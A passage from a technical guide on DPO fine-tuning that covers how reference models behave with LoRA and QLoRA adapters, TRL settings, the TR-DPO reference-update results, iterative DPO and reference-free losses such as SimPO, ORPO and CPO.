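| Load the SFT adapter twice and freeze one copy | 0.17 GB | The training code has to switch between named adapters |

Hugging Face says that loading **two instances** of the model works but is very inefficient. This setup is the easiest to reason about because the reference is a separate object that no switch can affect. Loading the second instance in 8-bit halves its size but introduces the rounding errors described for 8-bit references.

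**Merging.** LoRA's update is a matrix of the same shape as the weight matrix it modifies, so you can add the two and discard the adapter:

```
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(base_path)
sft  = PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "sft-adapter").merge_and_unload()
sft.save_pretrained("sft-merged")
tokenizer.save_pretrained("sft-merged")       # keeps the chat template with it

trainer = DPOTrainer(model="sft-merged", peft_config=LoraConfig(bias="none"),
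                     args=args, train_dataset=data)
```

Switching the new adapter off now gives the merged SFT model, which is the reference you want. The new adapter can have a different rank from the old one, but it works properly only with the merged checkpoint. Attaching it to the original base model leaves out the SFT stage, so you have to keep the merged weights or merge again after DPO.

**Loading the adapter twice.** In TRL 0.7.10, this takes two names:

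```
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(base, "sft-adapter",
                                  adapter_name="train", is_trainable=True)
model.load_adapter("sft-adapter", adapter_name="reference")

trainer = DPOTrainer(model, model_adapter_name="train",
                     ref_adapter_name="reference", ...)
```

The trainer activates the `reference` adapter for the reference pass, instead of switching adapters off, and returns to `train` for the policy pass. The final adapter contains the changes from both SFT and DPO and runs on the original base model. In a custom training loop, passing only the `train` weights to the optimizer prevents it from updating the frozen `reference` copy.

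A fourth way is to precompute the reference log-probabilities with your own script. Before the first DPO step, the base model plus the SFT adapter is exactly the SFT model, so the script can score the dataset with the adapter on and store the results. With TRL's `precompute_ref_log_probs=True`, the trainer does the scoring instead, and if it switches the adapter off first, it stores the base model's values.

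### Merging an adapter trained on a quantized base

QLoRA is LoRA on a base model whose frozen weights are stored in 4 bits, which brings an 8-billion-parameter base down to a little over 4 GB. It makes merging less exact. During SFT, the adapter was trained on top of the rounded weights, so it partly compensates for their rounding errors. Write $Q(W)$ for the rounded version of a weight matrix $W$ and $\Delta$ for the adapter's update. The SFT model is then $Q(W)+\Delta$, and there are three things a merge can produce:

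- $W+\Delta$, if you merge into the original 16-bit weights. This is the standard merge. The adapter now corrects for rounding errors that are no longer there.
- $Q(W)+\Delta$ in bf16, if you quantize the base first, merge, and convert the result. Hugging Face recommends this and credits Tim Dettmers with the advice. It reproduces the SFT model closely but takes 16 GB again.
- $Q(Q(W)+\Delta)$, if you then quantize the merged model so that DPO can use QLoRA too.

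The last step can erase part of the SFT stage. Suppose neighbouring 4-bit values are 0.004 apart and the adapter changed a weight by 0.0005. The old weight lies exactly on one of the 4-bit values, so quantizing the sum rounds it back to the old value, unless the scale of its block of weights has shifted. Larger changes survive, but only in rounded form.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, the standard merge leads to "1-2% reduced performance" and seems to cause more empty responses. The documentation doesn't name a model or benchmark, cite a source, or specify whether the percentages are relative. A loss of that size would also be hard to see on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard error of a single score can exceed one point. So the figure is only a practitioner's estimate from early in the library's history. The claim about empty responses is easier to check, by running the SFT model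 and the merged model on a few hundred prompts and counting how many responses are empty.

A bad merge mainly hurts the model you start training from. If you train a new adapter on the merged model, the policy and the reference both contain the merge error, so their log-probabilities still agree at the first step. They disagree if you mix merged and unmerged versions, for instance by training the original QLoRA adapter with a merged 16-bit model as a separate reference. That difference then enters the offset of every pair for the whole run.

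For a QLoRA project, the cleanest solution is to load the adapter twice, if the library supports it. If it doesn't and memory allows, the fallback is to merge $Q(W)+\Delta$ in bf16 and train ordinary LoRA on top.

### What current TRL does with an existing adapter

TRL 1.x no longer lists `model_adapter_name` or `ref_adapter_name` among its settings. *bump trl to 0.29* (hjh0119, 2026) proposes matching changes to ModelScope's training library Swift, and its summary lists `ref_adapter_name` as removed in TRL 0.29. An automated reviewer wrote that summary, so the exact version is uncertain, but the removal is consistent with TRL's current parameter list. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, the project deliberately spread its breaking changes over the 0.x releases, so an old script can stop working well before 1.0.

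An old script that still passes the two names should fail with an unknown-argument error. The greater risk is that someone then deletes the names to get the script running and assumes that the adapter called `reference` still has an effect.

The current documentation covers two cases.

If you name a checkpoint and pass a `peft_config`, the trainer adds a new adapter. *peft integration*, a Mintlify-hosted copy of the adapter guide, explains that the frozen base model then serves as the reference. The base model is whichever checkpoint you named. The guide's command-line example starts from Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, but its Python example starts from plain Qwen2-0.5B. Someone who copies the Python version runs DPO without any SFT stage. Policy and reference still start as the same pretrained model, so the first loss is the usual 0.693 and won't reveal the omission.

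If you already have an adapter, Hugging Face tells you to load it with `is_trainable=True` and pass the resulting model without a `peft_config`. TRL's default reference is the model as you pass it in, so it should include the SFT adapter, which would solve the problem. But the documentation doesn't explain how the trainer preserves the adapter's initial state. It could keep a frozen copy of the adapter or a second full model, but switching the adapter off would give the pretrained base again. A second full model is unlikely, because the same page says reference syncing doesn't work for adapter models that "do not keep a standalone `ref_model`".

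You can look for the copy directly:

```
trainer = DPOTrainer(model=peft_model, args=args, train_dataset=data)
print(trainer.model.peft_config.keys())       # names of all attached adapters
```

If the output includes an adapter you didn't load, the trainer has probably copied yours to use as the reference. If it lists only your adapter, it's safer to read the source of your installed version before relying on it, or to merge the adapter first. Merging works in any version because it doesn't depend on how the trainer treats an existing adapter.

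You can also pass a `ref_model` explicitly. According to the documentation, the current trainer uses it directly, but this has not always worked for adapters. In *ref_model not needed in Fine_tune_a_Mistral_7b_model_with_DPO.ipynb* on GitHub, a user reports that passing one caused a runtime error, and the fix was to leave it out. The current documentation says `ref_model` should be an ordinary model, not an adapter model, so the SFT adapter should be merged into it beforehand.

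The learning rate is also worth checking, whichever route you take. TRL keeps its default of $10^{-6}$ when you train an adapter, and at that rate the policy may hardly move away from its reference. Hugging Face suggests $5\times10^{-6}$ in one guide and about $10^{-5}$ in another.

### Other libraries

According to PyTorch, torchtune's switch treats the base model as the reference. Torchtune's LoRA recipe therefore needs a checkpoint that already includes the SFT stage, either from full-weight training or a merge.

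Unsloth, a library that speeds up LoRA training, uses TRL's DPO trainer. The example in Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning* guide loads a 4-bit version of the Zephyr SFT model and adds new LoRA weights of rank 64. The trainer switches these weights off to compute the reference, so the reference is the 4-bit SFT model, as it should be. If you instead loaded a pretrained base with your own SFT adapter, switching off the adapter would make the pretrained base the reference.

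Axolotl, a fine-tuning tool that also builds on TRL, uses the adapter switch by default, according to its commit *feat*. Setting `rl_adapter_ref_model: true` loads a separate reference model instead. This requires memory for a second model, and you still need to make sure it includes the SFT adapter.

For LLaMA-Factory and HALOs, a merged SFT checkpoint is the safest starting point, since it gives the right reference whether the library copies the model or switches an adapter off.

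### Which reference you get

| How you made the SFT model | How you train DPO | Reference | What to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-weight SFT | New adapter | SFT model | Name the SFT checkpoint, pass `peft_config`, leave `ref_model` empty |
| LoRA, then merged | New adapter | Merged SFT model | The same, with the merged checkpoint |
| LoRA, then merged | All weights | Merged SFT model, as a second copy | Name the merged checkpoint for both models |
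| LoRA or QLoRA, not merged | Same adapter, plain switch | Pretrained base model (wrong) | Merge first, or load the adapter twice |
| LoRA or QLoRA, not merged | Same adapter, TRL 0.7.10 | Frozen copy of the SFT adapter on the base | Load the adapter twice and set both adapter names |
| LoRA or QLoRA, not merged | Same adapter, TRL 1.x | SFT model according to the documentation | Check the attached adapters, or merge first |
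| QLoRA, merged and quantized again | New adapter | The requantized model | Compare it with the original SFT model before training |
| No SFT stage | New adapter | Pretrained base model | Fine-tune first |

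## Updating the reference during training

All the setups so far measure the policy against one frozen model. Training code can instead replace that model partway through the run, so that the loss measures progress from a more recent version of the policy. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this with DPO, IPO and KTO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, and called the resulting methods TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO. TR stands for trust region, an optimization term for a limited area around the current point that a step may not leave.

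### Hard and soft updates

A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference at a fixed interval. A soft update moves the reference only part of the way, and in the paper it runs after every optimizer step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \mu\,\theta + (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

The mixing weight $\mu$, which the paper and TRL both call alpha, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the reference stays frozen, and at 1 the soft update becomes a hard one. In a custom loop with a live reference, a few lines cover both:

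```
optimizer.step()
if step % interval == 0:
    with torch.no_grad():
        for r, p in zip(reference.parameters(), policy.parameters()):
            r.lerp_(p.to(r.dtype), mix)       # mix = 1.0 is a hard update
```

Suppose an update comes when the policy margin of the example pair has reached −12, with beta at 0.1:

| | Reference margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −20 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
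| After a hard update | −12 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After one soft update with a mixing weight of 0.6 | about −15.2 | 0.546 | 0.42 |

The policy is the same in all three rows. The last row assumes the margin changes in proportion to the weights, which is roughly true for small changes. A hard update also resets the logged implicit rewards to zero, so the curves jump even though the policy hasn't changed.

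### The argument for resetting the loss

As a pair's gradient weight $w$ shrinks, so does the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. On one pair the curvature is

$$\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta^2\, w(1-w)\,\nabla m_\theta \nabla m_\theta^{\top} - \beta\, w\,\nabla^2 m_\theta$$

Both terms contain $w$. For the example pair, $w(1-w)$ has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.21, but for a pair with a scaled margin of 4, it has fallen to 0.018. A hard update returns it to 0.25 for both pairs.

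Gorbatovski and colleagues connect this to overoptimization, where a policy gets worse as it moves further from its reference. They suspect that the flat loss makes it hard to reverse the decline once both completions have begun to lose probability to other text, and that restoring the curvature helps.

Judging by the gradient formula alone, I would call this argument incomplete. The reference never changes the direction of a pair's gradient, so the formula gives no reason why further training on a pair should raise the probability of a chosen completion that earlier training lowered. Updating the reference does change the balance between pairs, because those that the policy already separates well once again count as much as the others.

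The paper's toy experiment does show the effect. Gorbatovski and colleagues took a tiny recurrent network that could produce nine different sequences, fine-tuned it on three of them, and then trained it on one preference pair for 200 epochs, with 100 random seeds. With a frozen reference, DPO and IPO moved probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. When the reference was updated, those seven lost probability and the chosen sequence gained it. KTO did not have this problem even with a frozen reference. But training on one pair 200 times saturates it far more than any pair in a normal run of one to three epochs, so the toy experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens with a real dataset.

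### What still limits the policy

After an update, beta no longer limits the distance from the SFT model, only the distance from the new reference. If the policy reached its optimum before each hard update, then after $k$ updates the optimal policy margin would be

$$m^{*} = m_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{k+1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen completion. This is the optimum of ordinary DPO with beta divided by $k+1$. For the example pair with 75% of raters and a beta of 0.1, the optimal margin is −9 with no update, +2 with one and +13 with two. One update is therefore enough for the policy to flip the order of this pessimistic pair, which a frozen reference would allow only if more than 88% of raters agreed. A pair with a wrong label gets the same extra room in the wrong direction.

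Real runs don't reach the optimum between updates, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves. No term in the loss keeps it near the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this and argue that moving away is fine as long as the metrics improve. That is reasonable if the metrics measure what you care about, but riskier if you rely on the SFT model for behavior that the preference pairs don't cover, such as an output format.

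### Results on Llama 3

The largest gains come from Llama 3 8B. In the "Base" runs, the SFT model comes from the pretrained model and the UltraChat dialogues, and the pairs from UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" runs, Meta's instruct model wrote eight answers per prompt, and PairRM, a ranking model, picked the best and the worst. Every run lasted one epoch. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of about 0.8 points:

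| Starting model | Loss | Frozen reference | Soft updates, mixing weight 0.8 | Hard update every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (SFT scores 8.5) | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruct (scores 24.9) | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores in the frozen-reference column from the *SimPO* paper and replicated its setup for their own training runs. Any remaining difference between the two setups would look like an effect of updating the reference.

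Their own ablation mostly answers this worry, because all the runs with updates came from one team. At a batch size of 128, one epoch of UltraFeedback has about 478 steps, so the interval fixes the number of hard updates:

| Interval in steps | Hard updates in the run | DPO on Llama 3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 20.3 |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7 |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3 |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 29 | 26.4 |

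Going from one update to fourteen added 7.4 points, a comparison that uses no copied numbers. Update intervals below 16 steps made training and generation unstable, as did a soft mixing weight of 0.9, so the best settings are close to unstable ones. KTO did better with fewer updates and reached 20.7 with a single one at step 256.

An interval of 32 and a mixing weight of 0.8 were the best DPO settings on AlpacaEval 2, so scores on that benchmark slightly overstate their benefit. Arena-Hard is a fairer check. On Arena-Hard, the DPO score for the Base model rose from 15.9 to 21.3 with soft updates and to 20.2 with hard updates. For the Instruct model, it rose from 32.6 to 34.7 with soft updates and fell to 32.4 with hard updates. The confidence intervals for the Instruct scores are two to three points either way, so the gain from soft updates is doubtful.

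Length may also explain part of the Instruct result. DPO's raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by about 9 points with updates, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only about 3, which suggests that the answers got longer.

The gains also don't extend to general ability. On MixEval, a mix of knowledge and reasoning tasks, the Base model averaged 71.2 with ordinary DPO, 71.1 with soft updates and 71.3 with hard ones, so the extra distance from the SFT model didn't noticeably lower these scores. Two automated jailbreak methods succeeded against nearly every version of the model, with or without updates.

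A GPT-4 model judged both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and GPT-4 also scored the UltraFeedback completions that the Base model trained on. A policy that moves further towards the kind of responses GPT-4 rates highly will score higher on such benchmarks, whether or not people prefer its responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues question whether such automatic judges suit the comparison.

### Mixed results on Pythia

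The paper's other experiments use Pythia models of three sizes. GPT-4 compared answers from each updated model with those of its frozen-reference counterpart on 500 test prompts. For DPO at a beta of 0.05, the percentages of wins and losses were as follows (the rest are ties):

| Model size | Update | Anthropic's dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | Soft, 0.6 | 42.4 to 32.4 | 46.4 to 41.8 |
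| | Hard, every 512 steps | 39.8 to 36.8 | 47.4 to 42.0 |
| 6.9B | Soft, 0.6 | 35.0 to 40.6 | 40.0 to 47.8 |
| | Hard, every 512 steps | 39.6 to 37.4 | 49.4 to 41.0 |
| 12B | Soft, 0.6 | 40.0 to 36.0 | 43.8 to 45.0 |
| | Hard, every 512 steps | 39.4 to 34.2 | 42.0 to 45.6 |

The updated model lost four of the twelve comparisons. The gap between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of these differences could be noise. When IPO and KTO are included, hard updates came out ahead in 15 of 18 comparisons and soft updates in 10 of 18.

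Statistical tests on the 2.8B model favor both settings on both datasets, but the p-values for the summaries are 0.0488 and 0.0491. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried eight mixing weights and up to five intervals, so those two results would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The gains from hard updates on the summaries are hard to explain. With 73,396 pairs and a batch size of 128, the run has about 573 steps, so an interval of 512 produces a single update with about 60 steps left. If the learning rate decays linearly to zero, it is by then at 13% of its peak. Until that update, the run is identical in procedure to one without updates. Yet the 6.9B model trained with the update beats its counterpart by 8 points with DPO and by 14 with IPO. Unless the paper defines a step differently, I don't see how the last 60 steps could produce these gains, and differences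 between training runs may account for much of them.

KTO gave erratic results on the dialogues. With a reference update every 512 steps, the 2.8B model won 40.4% of its comparisons and lost 33.6%, but with an update every 1,024 steps it won 11.8% and lost 79.0%. The longer interval meant one late update instead of two, which is a smaller change to the method, so such a large drop looks like an unstable run rather than an effect of the interval.

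### Quality at equal distance from the SFT model

Hard updates act like a lower beta, so simply lowering beta might work just as well. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this by training the 2.8B Pythia model at several betas and plotting quality against the KL divergence from the SFT model. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

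At small distances, the methods scored about the same. At larger distances, ordinary DPO, IPO and KTO declined earlier, while the versions that update the reference model peaked later and higher. When answers were equally diverse, the versions with updates also got better ratings.

One comparison from this experiment fits the formula for repeated updates surprisingly well. The dialogue data give about 1,256 steps, so an interval of 512 means two hard updates, which should act like dividing beta by three. To get the same KL divergence, the paper used a beta of 0.03 with updates and 0.01 without. At that distance, the model with updates gave both the chosen and the rejected completions higher log-probabilities, so less probability had gone to other text. (The soft version matched at 0.03 as well, which the formula for hard updates doesn't cover, so the exact factor may be luck.)

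This is the best evidence that updating the reference does more than loosen the limit on how far the policy can move. But it comes from one small model trained on one dataset, with GPT-4 judging responses to 150 prompts.

### How old a soft reference is

Under soft updates, the reference is a weighted average of all earlier policies, with most of the weight on recent ones. Its average age is $(1-\mu)/\mu$ steps, where $\mu$ is the mixing weight, or 0.67 steps at $\mu = 0.6$.

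A reference this recent barely differs from the policy. Suppose the margin of the example pair rises by 8 over 250 steps, or 0.032 per step. The reference margin then trails by about 0.02. At beta 0.1, the gradient weight is 0.4995 and stays there while the margin keeps rising at that rate. Every pair has practically the same weight throughout, which amounts to the unweighted training that Rafailov et al. found to degenerate.

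The reported scores don't fit this arithmetic. Here they are for DPO on Llama 3 8B Base:

| Update | Average age of the reference | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, 0.1 at every step | 9 steps | 17.2 |
| Hard, every 16 steps | 7.5 steps | 26.4 |
| Soft, 0.6 at every step | 0.67 steps | 23.0 |
| Soft, 0.8 at every step | 0.25 steps | 27.3 |

The first two rows use references of nearly the same age, but their scores are 9 points apart. A mixing weight of 0.8 at every step should behave much like a hard update at every step, which is far more frequent than the 16-step interval at which hard updates became unstable.

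The effect of beta also suggests that the gradient weight moved away from 0.5. If it had stayed there, beta would only have scaled the gradient, and Adam largely cancels a constant scale. But on Pythia, soft updates made the model repeat words at a beta of 0.01 and not at higher values. The experiments may have applied soft updates at longer intervals than the paper describes, which would explain all of this, but this is a guess. Until someone settles the question, hard updates are the safer choice because an interval leaves less room for interpretation.

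### TRL's settings

In TRL, `sync_ref_model=True` turns on reference model updates. By default, TRL partially copies the policy into the reference every 512 steps (`ref_model_sync_steps`), with a mixing weight of 0.6 (`ref_model_mixup_alpha`). Hugging Face credits the TR-DPO paper for the feature, and its *Paper Index*, which lists configurations for reproducing published methods, gives this combination as the paper's setting. However, the paper uses the two values in separate methods, with the 0.6 weight in its soft update and the 512-step interval in its hard update.

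The default interval can also be longer than the whole run. With 64,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, one epoch has 500 steps, so the update never happens and you get ordinary DPO without any warning. Over TRL's default of three epochs, it happens twice, at steps 512 and 1,024. After the second update, the reference is 60% the policy from step 1,024, 24% the policy from step 512 and 16% the SFT model. On a single GPU with the default batch size of 8, the same data give 8,000 steps and 15 updates per epoch. It therefore makes sense to work out the number of steps before setting the interval.

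To get the updates that the paper describes, set both values yourself:

```
# Hard update every 32 steps
DPOConfig(sync_ref_model=True, ref_model_mixup_alpha=1.0,
          ref_model_sync_steps=32)

# Soft update after every step
DPOConfig(sync_ref_model=True, ref_model_mixup_alpha=0.6,
          ref_model_sync_steps=1)
```

Updating the reference adds little training time. On UltraFeedback, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 4.0% more training time for DPO with soft updates and 2.9% more with hard updates. The main drawback is that you need to keep the reference model loaded, because precomputed reference log-probabilities are out of date after the first update.

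A few things can go wrong in practice:

- **Restarts.** The reference is now part of the training state, so a checkpoint has to include it. Suppose the last hard update set the reference margin of the example pair to −12 and the policy has since reached −5. If the job restarts with the SFT model as reference, the gradient weight drops from 0.33 to 0.18.
- **Rounding.** With a mixing weight below 0.5, a bf16 reference can get stuck. If a weight is one rounding step away from the policy's, moving it 40% of the way rounds back to the old value, every time. Keeping the reference in float32 avoids this.
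- **Adapters.** In an adapter run without a separate reference model, you need your own loop, where a hard update copies the trained adapter into the frozen one. Soft updates are harder, because averaging LoRA's two matrices separately doesn't give the average of their products.

TRL has a callback for BEMA, a bias-corrected moving average of the weights. Hugging Face shows it with the SFT trainer, where it steadies the model being trained. A moving average could also serve as a slow reference. With a mixing weight of 0.01 per step, it would be 99 steps old on average, about the same as with a hard update every 200 steps. But BEMA is meant to reduce lag, as the title of its paper, *EMA Without the Lag*, suggests, and a reference needs some lag, or the difference between the policy and reference margins stays near zero. Before using the callback this way, it's worth checking in your installed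 version whether it writes to the reference model at all, and how often.

### Updating between rounds

You can also keep the reference frozen within a stage of training and replace it only between stages. sDPO does this with a fixed dataset. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes it as splitting the preference pairs into parts and training on them in turn, with the latest policy as the reference for the next part. If each part gets one epoch, this is almost the same as a hard update at every boundary, except that the optimizer and learning-rate schedule may restart. You can also precompute the reference scores again, by scoring each part just before training on it. This takes the same total compute as scoring the whole dataset once.

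Iterative DPO also collects new data. In each round, the current policy writes several answers per prompt, a reward model or another judge turns them into preference pairs, and DPO trains on those pairs. The reference is usually the previous round's policy, but it can also be the original SFT model. If the underlying preferences stay the same, three rounds with a beta of 0.1 and the previous policy as reference have the same optimum as a single run from the SFT model with a beta of 0.033. If the SFT model is the reference in every round, the optimum is the same as for a single run with a beta of 0.1, and later rounds mainly supply fresher pairs.

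Fu and Xue ran three rounds with the previous policy as reference. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and then used 12,000 examples for DPO at a beta of 0.1. UltraRM-13B, a reward model, scored the new answers after each round. To imitate bad labels, they swapped the two completions in a random share of the pairs. GPT-4.1-nano compared the results with the SFT model's answers on a test set of 1,000 examples, so a win rate of 50 means no progress:

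| Share of swapped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 2, merged reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, replacing the reference each round did no visible harm. With 10% of labels swapped, the third round scored 1.8 points lower than the second, which is not much more than the standard error of one score (about 1.6). The drop was clearer on prompts from UltraFeedback, which the training data didn't cover, where the score fell from 57.4 to 51.1.

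Fu and Xue conclude that errors from noisy labels build up because each round inherits them through its reference. But no run in the study keeps the SFT model as the reference in all three rounds, so you can't separate the effect of the moving reference from that of more training on noisy pairs. The decline at 70% noise doesn't require inherited errors, because most labels are then reversed and a model that learns from them correctly gets worse every round. The study reports 61.8 for sDPO at 10% noise, about the same as the second round of iterative DPO.

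TPMM-DPO's proposed remedy is the merged reference in the last two columns. After each round, the method averages the weights of all the policies so far and uses the result as the next reference. It learns each policy's share of the average by minimizing a reference-free preference loss, while the policies themselves stay frozen. An extra term rewards more even shares, because without it the average tends to collapse onto a single policy. At 10% noise, leaving out that term lowered the final score from 68.4 to 63.0.

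Averaging restores some of the constraint that updating the reference removes. If the average were half SFT model and half first-round policy, the reference margin of the example pair would be about −16. The second round would then start with a gradient weight of 0.40, between the 0.31 from using the SFT model as the reference and the 0.50 from using the latest policy. A plain average of the policies reached 63.7 in round three, 4 points above ordinary iterative DPO, so the added constraint probably helps. But rDPO, which corrects the loss for the expected share of wrong labels, reached 65.9 without merging. If noisy labels are your main problem, it's simpler to try rDPO first, which TRL supports with `loss_type="robust"`.

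The reference can also change along with the training method. In *Mixed Preference Optimization*, Gou and Nguyen (2024) first trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on pairs of responses that a reward model scored far apart. They then switched to PPO on the remaining prompts, with the DPO model as reference. On Anthropic's dialogues, the average reward was 2.80 with the better of their two thresholds for the score gap and 2.22 with the other, compared with 2.51 for PPO with the SFT model as reference. The policy's starting point and the data changed too, so the better result can't be credited to the reference alone.

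For iterative DPO, you can run the missing comparison yourself by scoring the second round's pairs with both the SFT model and the first-round policy. You would then train once with each set of log-probabilities and compare the two trained models on prompts from outside the training data. The second scoring pass takes a fraction of the compute of a training run, and you can use the result to choose the reference for later rounds.

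## Training without a reference model

The simplest reference-free loss is DPO with the reference margin set to zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, m_\theta\big)$$

Older versions of TRL had a `reference_free` switch for training without a reference model. In the trainer code that Yuan and colleagues print, the switch replaces the reference margins with zeros before the subtraction.

As the first section showed, removing the reference model's offset changes the example pair's scaled margin from 0.8 to −1.2, with a loss of 1.463 and a gradient weight of 0.77. Without the offset, the weight can't fall below 0.5 until the policy gives the chosen completion the higher probability. This appeals to people bothered by how seldom DPO reverses the ranking of a pair when the reference model favors the rejected completion.

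### What the loss gives up

With the reference margin at zero, pairs no longer start with equal gradient weights. The example pair starts at 0.88, and a pair that the SFT model ranks correctly by a margin of 20 starts at 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the SFT model gets wrong, including those that only look wrong because the chosen completion is longer.

The pull towards the starting model also disappears. Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to a different reinforcement learning objective, in which an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty:

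$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;+\;\beta\,H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H$ is the policy's average negative log-probability on its own completions, so the bonus favours policies that spread their probability widely. The optimal policy is now proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ and no longer depends on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen completion, the optimal policy margin at beta 0.1 is +11 for every such pair, regardless of the SFT model. With the reference, it was −9 for the example pair. Training still starts from the SFT model, but only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves from it.

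Cerebras, an AI chip company whose training library adapts TRL's DPO loss, describes its `reference_free` option as using an implicit reference model that gives all responses equal probability. Such a model gives a fluent answer the same probability as a random string, and nearly all of its probability lies on very long strings because there are far more of them than short ones.

### Why the answers get longer

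Liu and colleagues compared this loss with DPO on the Mistral 7B SFT model from their beta sweep, tuning beta for each objective. They also tried a third objective, which uses the frozen SFT model as a reference but computes its log-probability for each completion without the prompt. The loss subtracts that log-probability from the policy's.

| Objective | Best beta | AlpacaEval 2 | Average length in tokens | Pairs the policy ranks correctly |
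|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 7.57 | 205 | 43.5% |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 359 | 60.5% |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 745 | 69.7% |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 389 | 60.2% |

Removing the reference model lowered the score by 3.4 points and doubled the length of the answers. The score difference is about twice its standard error if the two scores are independent, and it comes from one model, so the increase in length is the clearer result. The reference-free policy ranked the most pairs correctly but produced worse answers than the DPO policy, which is another reason not to use ranking accuracy as a measure of answer quality.

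The best beta of 100 is surprisingly large compared with 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy helps prevent degenerate text. A simpler explanation is the gradient weight. At a beta of 100, the example pair has a scaled margin of −1,200 and a gradient weight of practically 1. Once the policy margin reaches +0.05, the weight is below 0.01. The loss therefore pushes every misranked pair at nearly full strength until its order flips, then soon has almost no effect on it. This cutoff is crude, but a small beta would keep pushing pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

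The prompt-blind reference is informative because it kept the answers nearly as short as DPO's. A completion's log-probability falls with each extra token whether or not the model sees the prompt, so subtracting even this poor reference cancels much of the effect of length. It seems that a good part of what a reference contributes is a length correction. (The prompt clearly matters too, given the 2.6 points between this objective and DPO.)

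The length problem shows up at the end-of-sequence token, which appears once in each complete answer. If the policy lowers that token's log-probability by 5 in both completions of the example pair, their log-probabilities go from −118 and −106 to −123 and −111. The margin is still −12, so the DPO loss and the reference-free loss both stay the same. But if the policy used to end an answer at its natural close with probability 0.9, it now does so with probability 0.006, and the answer runs on.

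DPO has the same blind spot, as the falling end-of-sequence probabilities in the beta sweep showed. When Liu and colleagues compared objectives, the reference-free loss drove the end-of-sequence token's probability to greater extremes than DPO did, but that probability differed less between chosen and rejected completions. They conclude that the reference stabilises the model's behavior. They averaged over every beta they tried, including poor ones, so their results don't establish that a well-tuned reference-free run has the same fault.

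### SimPO, ORPO and CPO

The published reference-free methods all add something to make up for the missing reference. Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the policy's log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions, and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their lengths in tokens.

**SimPO** divides each log-probability by the completion's length and requires the chosen completion to win by a fixed target $\gamma$:

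$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\,\ell_w-\frac{\beta}{n_l}\,\ell_l-\gamma\Big)$$

Length normalisation replaces the length correction that a reference provides. The target $\gamma$ replaces the per-pair offset with one constant for the whole dataset.

**ORPO** adds the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen completion to a comparison of odds. With $p$ for the exponential of a completion's average log-probability per token,

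$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\frac{\ell_w}{n_w}\;-\;\lambda\,\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

Because the first term is supervised fine-tuning, ORPO can start from a pretrained base model and do both stages in one run.

**CPO** combines the plain reference-free loss with the same kind of likelihood term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\ell_w}{n_w}$$

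The three losses treat the example pair quite differently. The table uses a beta of 2 and a target of 0.5 for SimPO, a beta of 0.1 and $\alpha = 1$ for CPO, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 for ORPO:

| Loss | Value inside the logistic function | Preference loss | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 0.05 | 0.67 | none |
| ORPO | 0.46 | 0.49, which counts for 0.049 after weighting | 0.79 |
| CPO | −1.2 | 1.46 | 0.79 |

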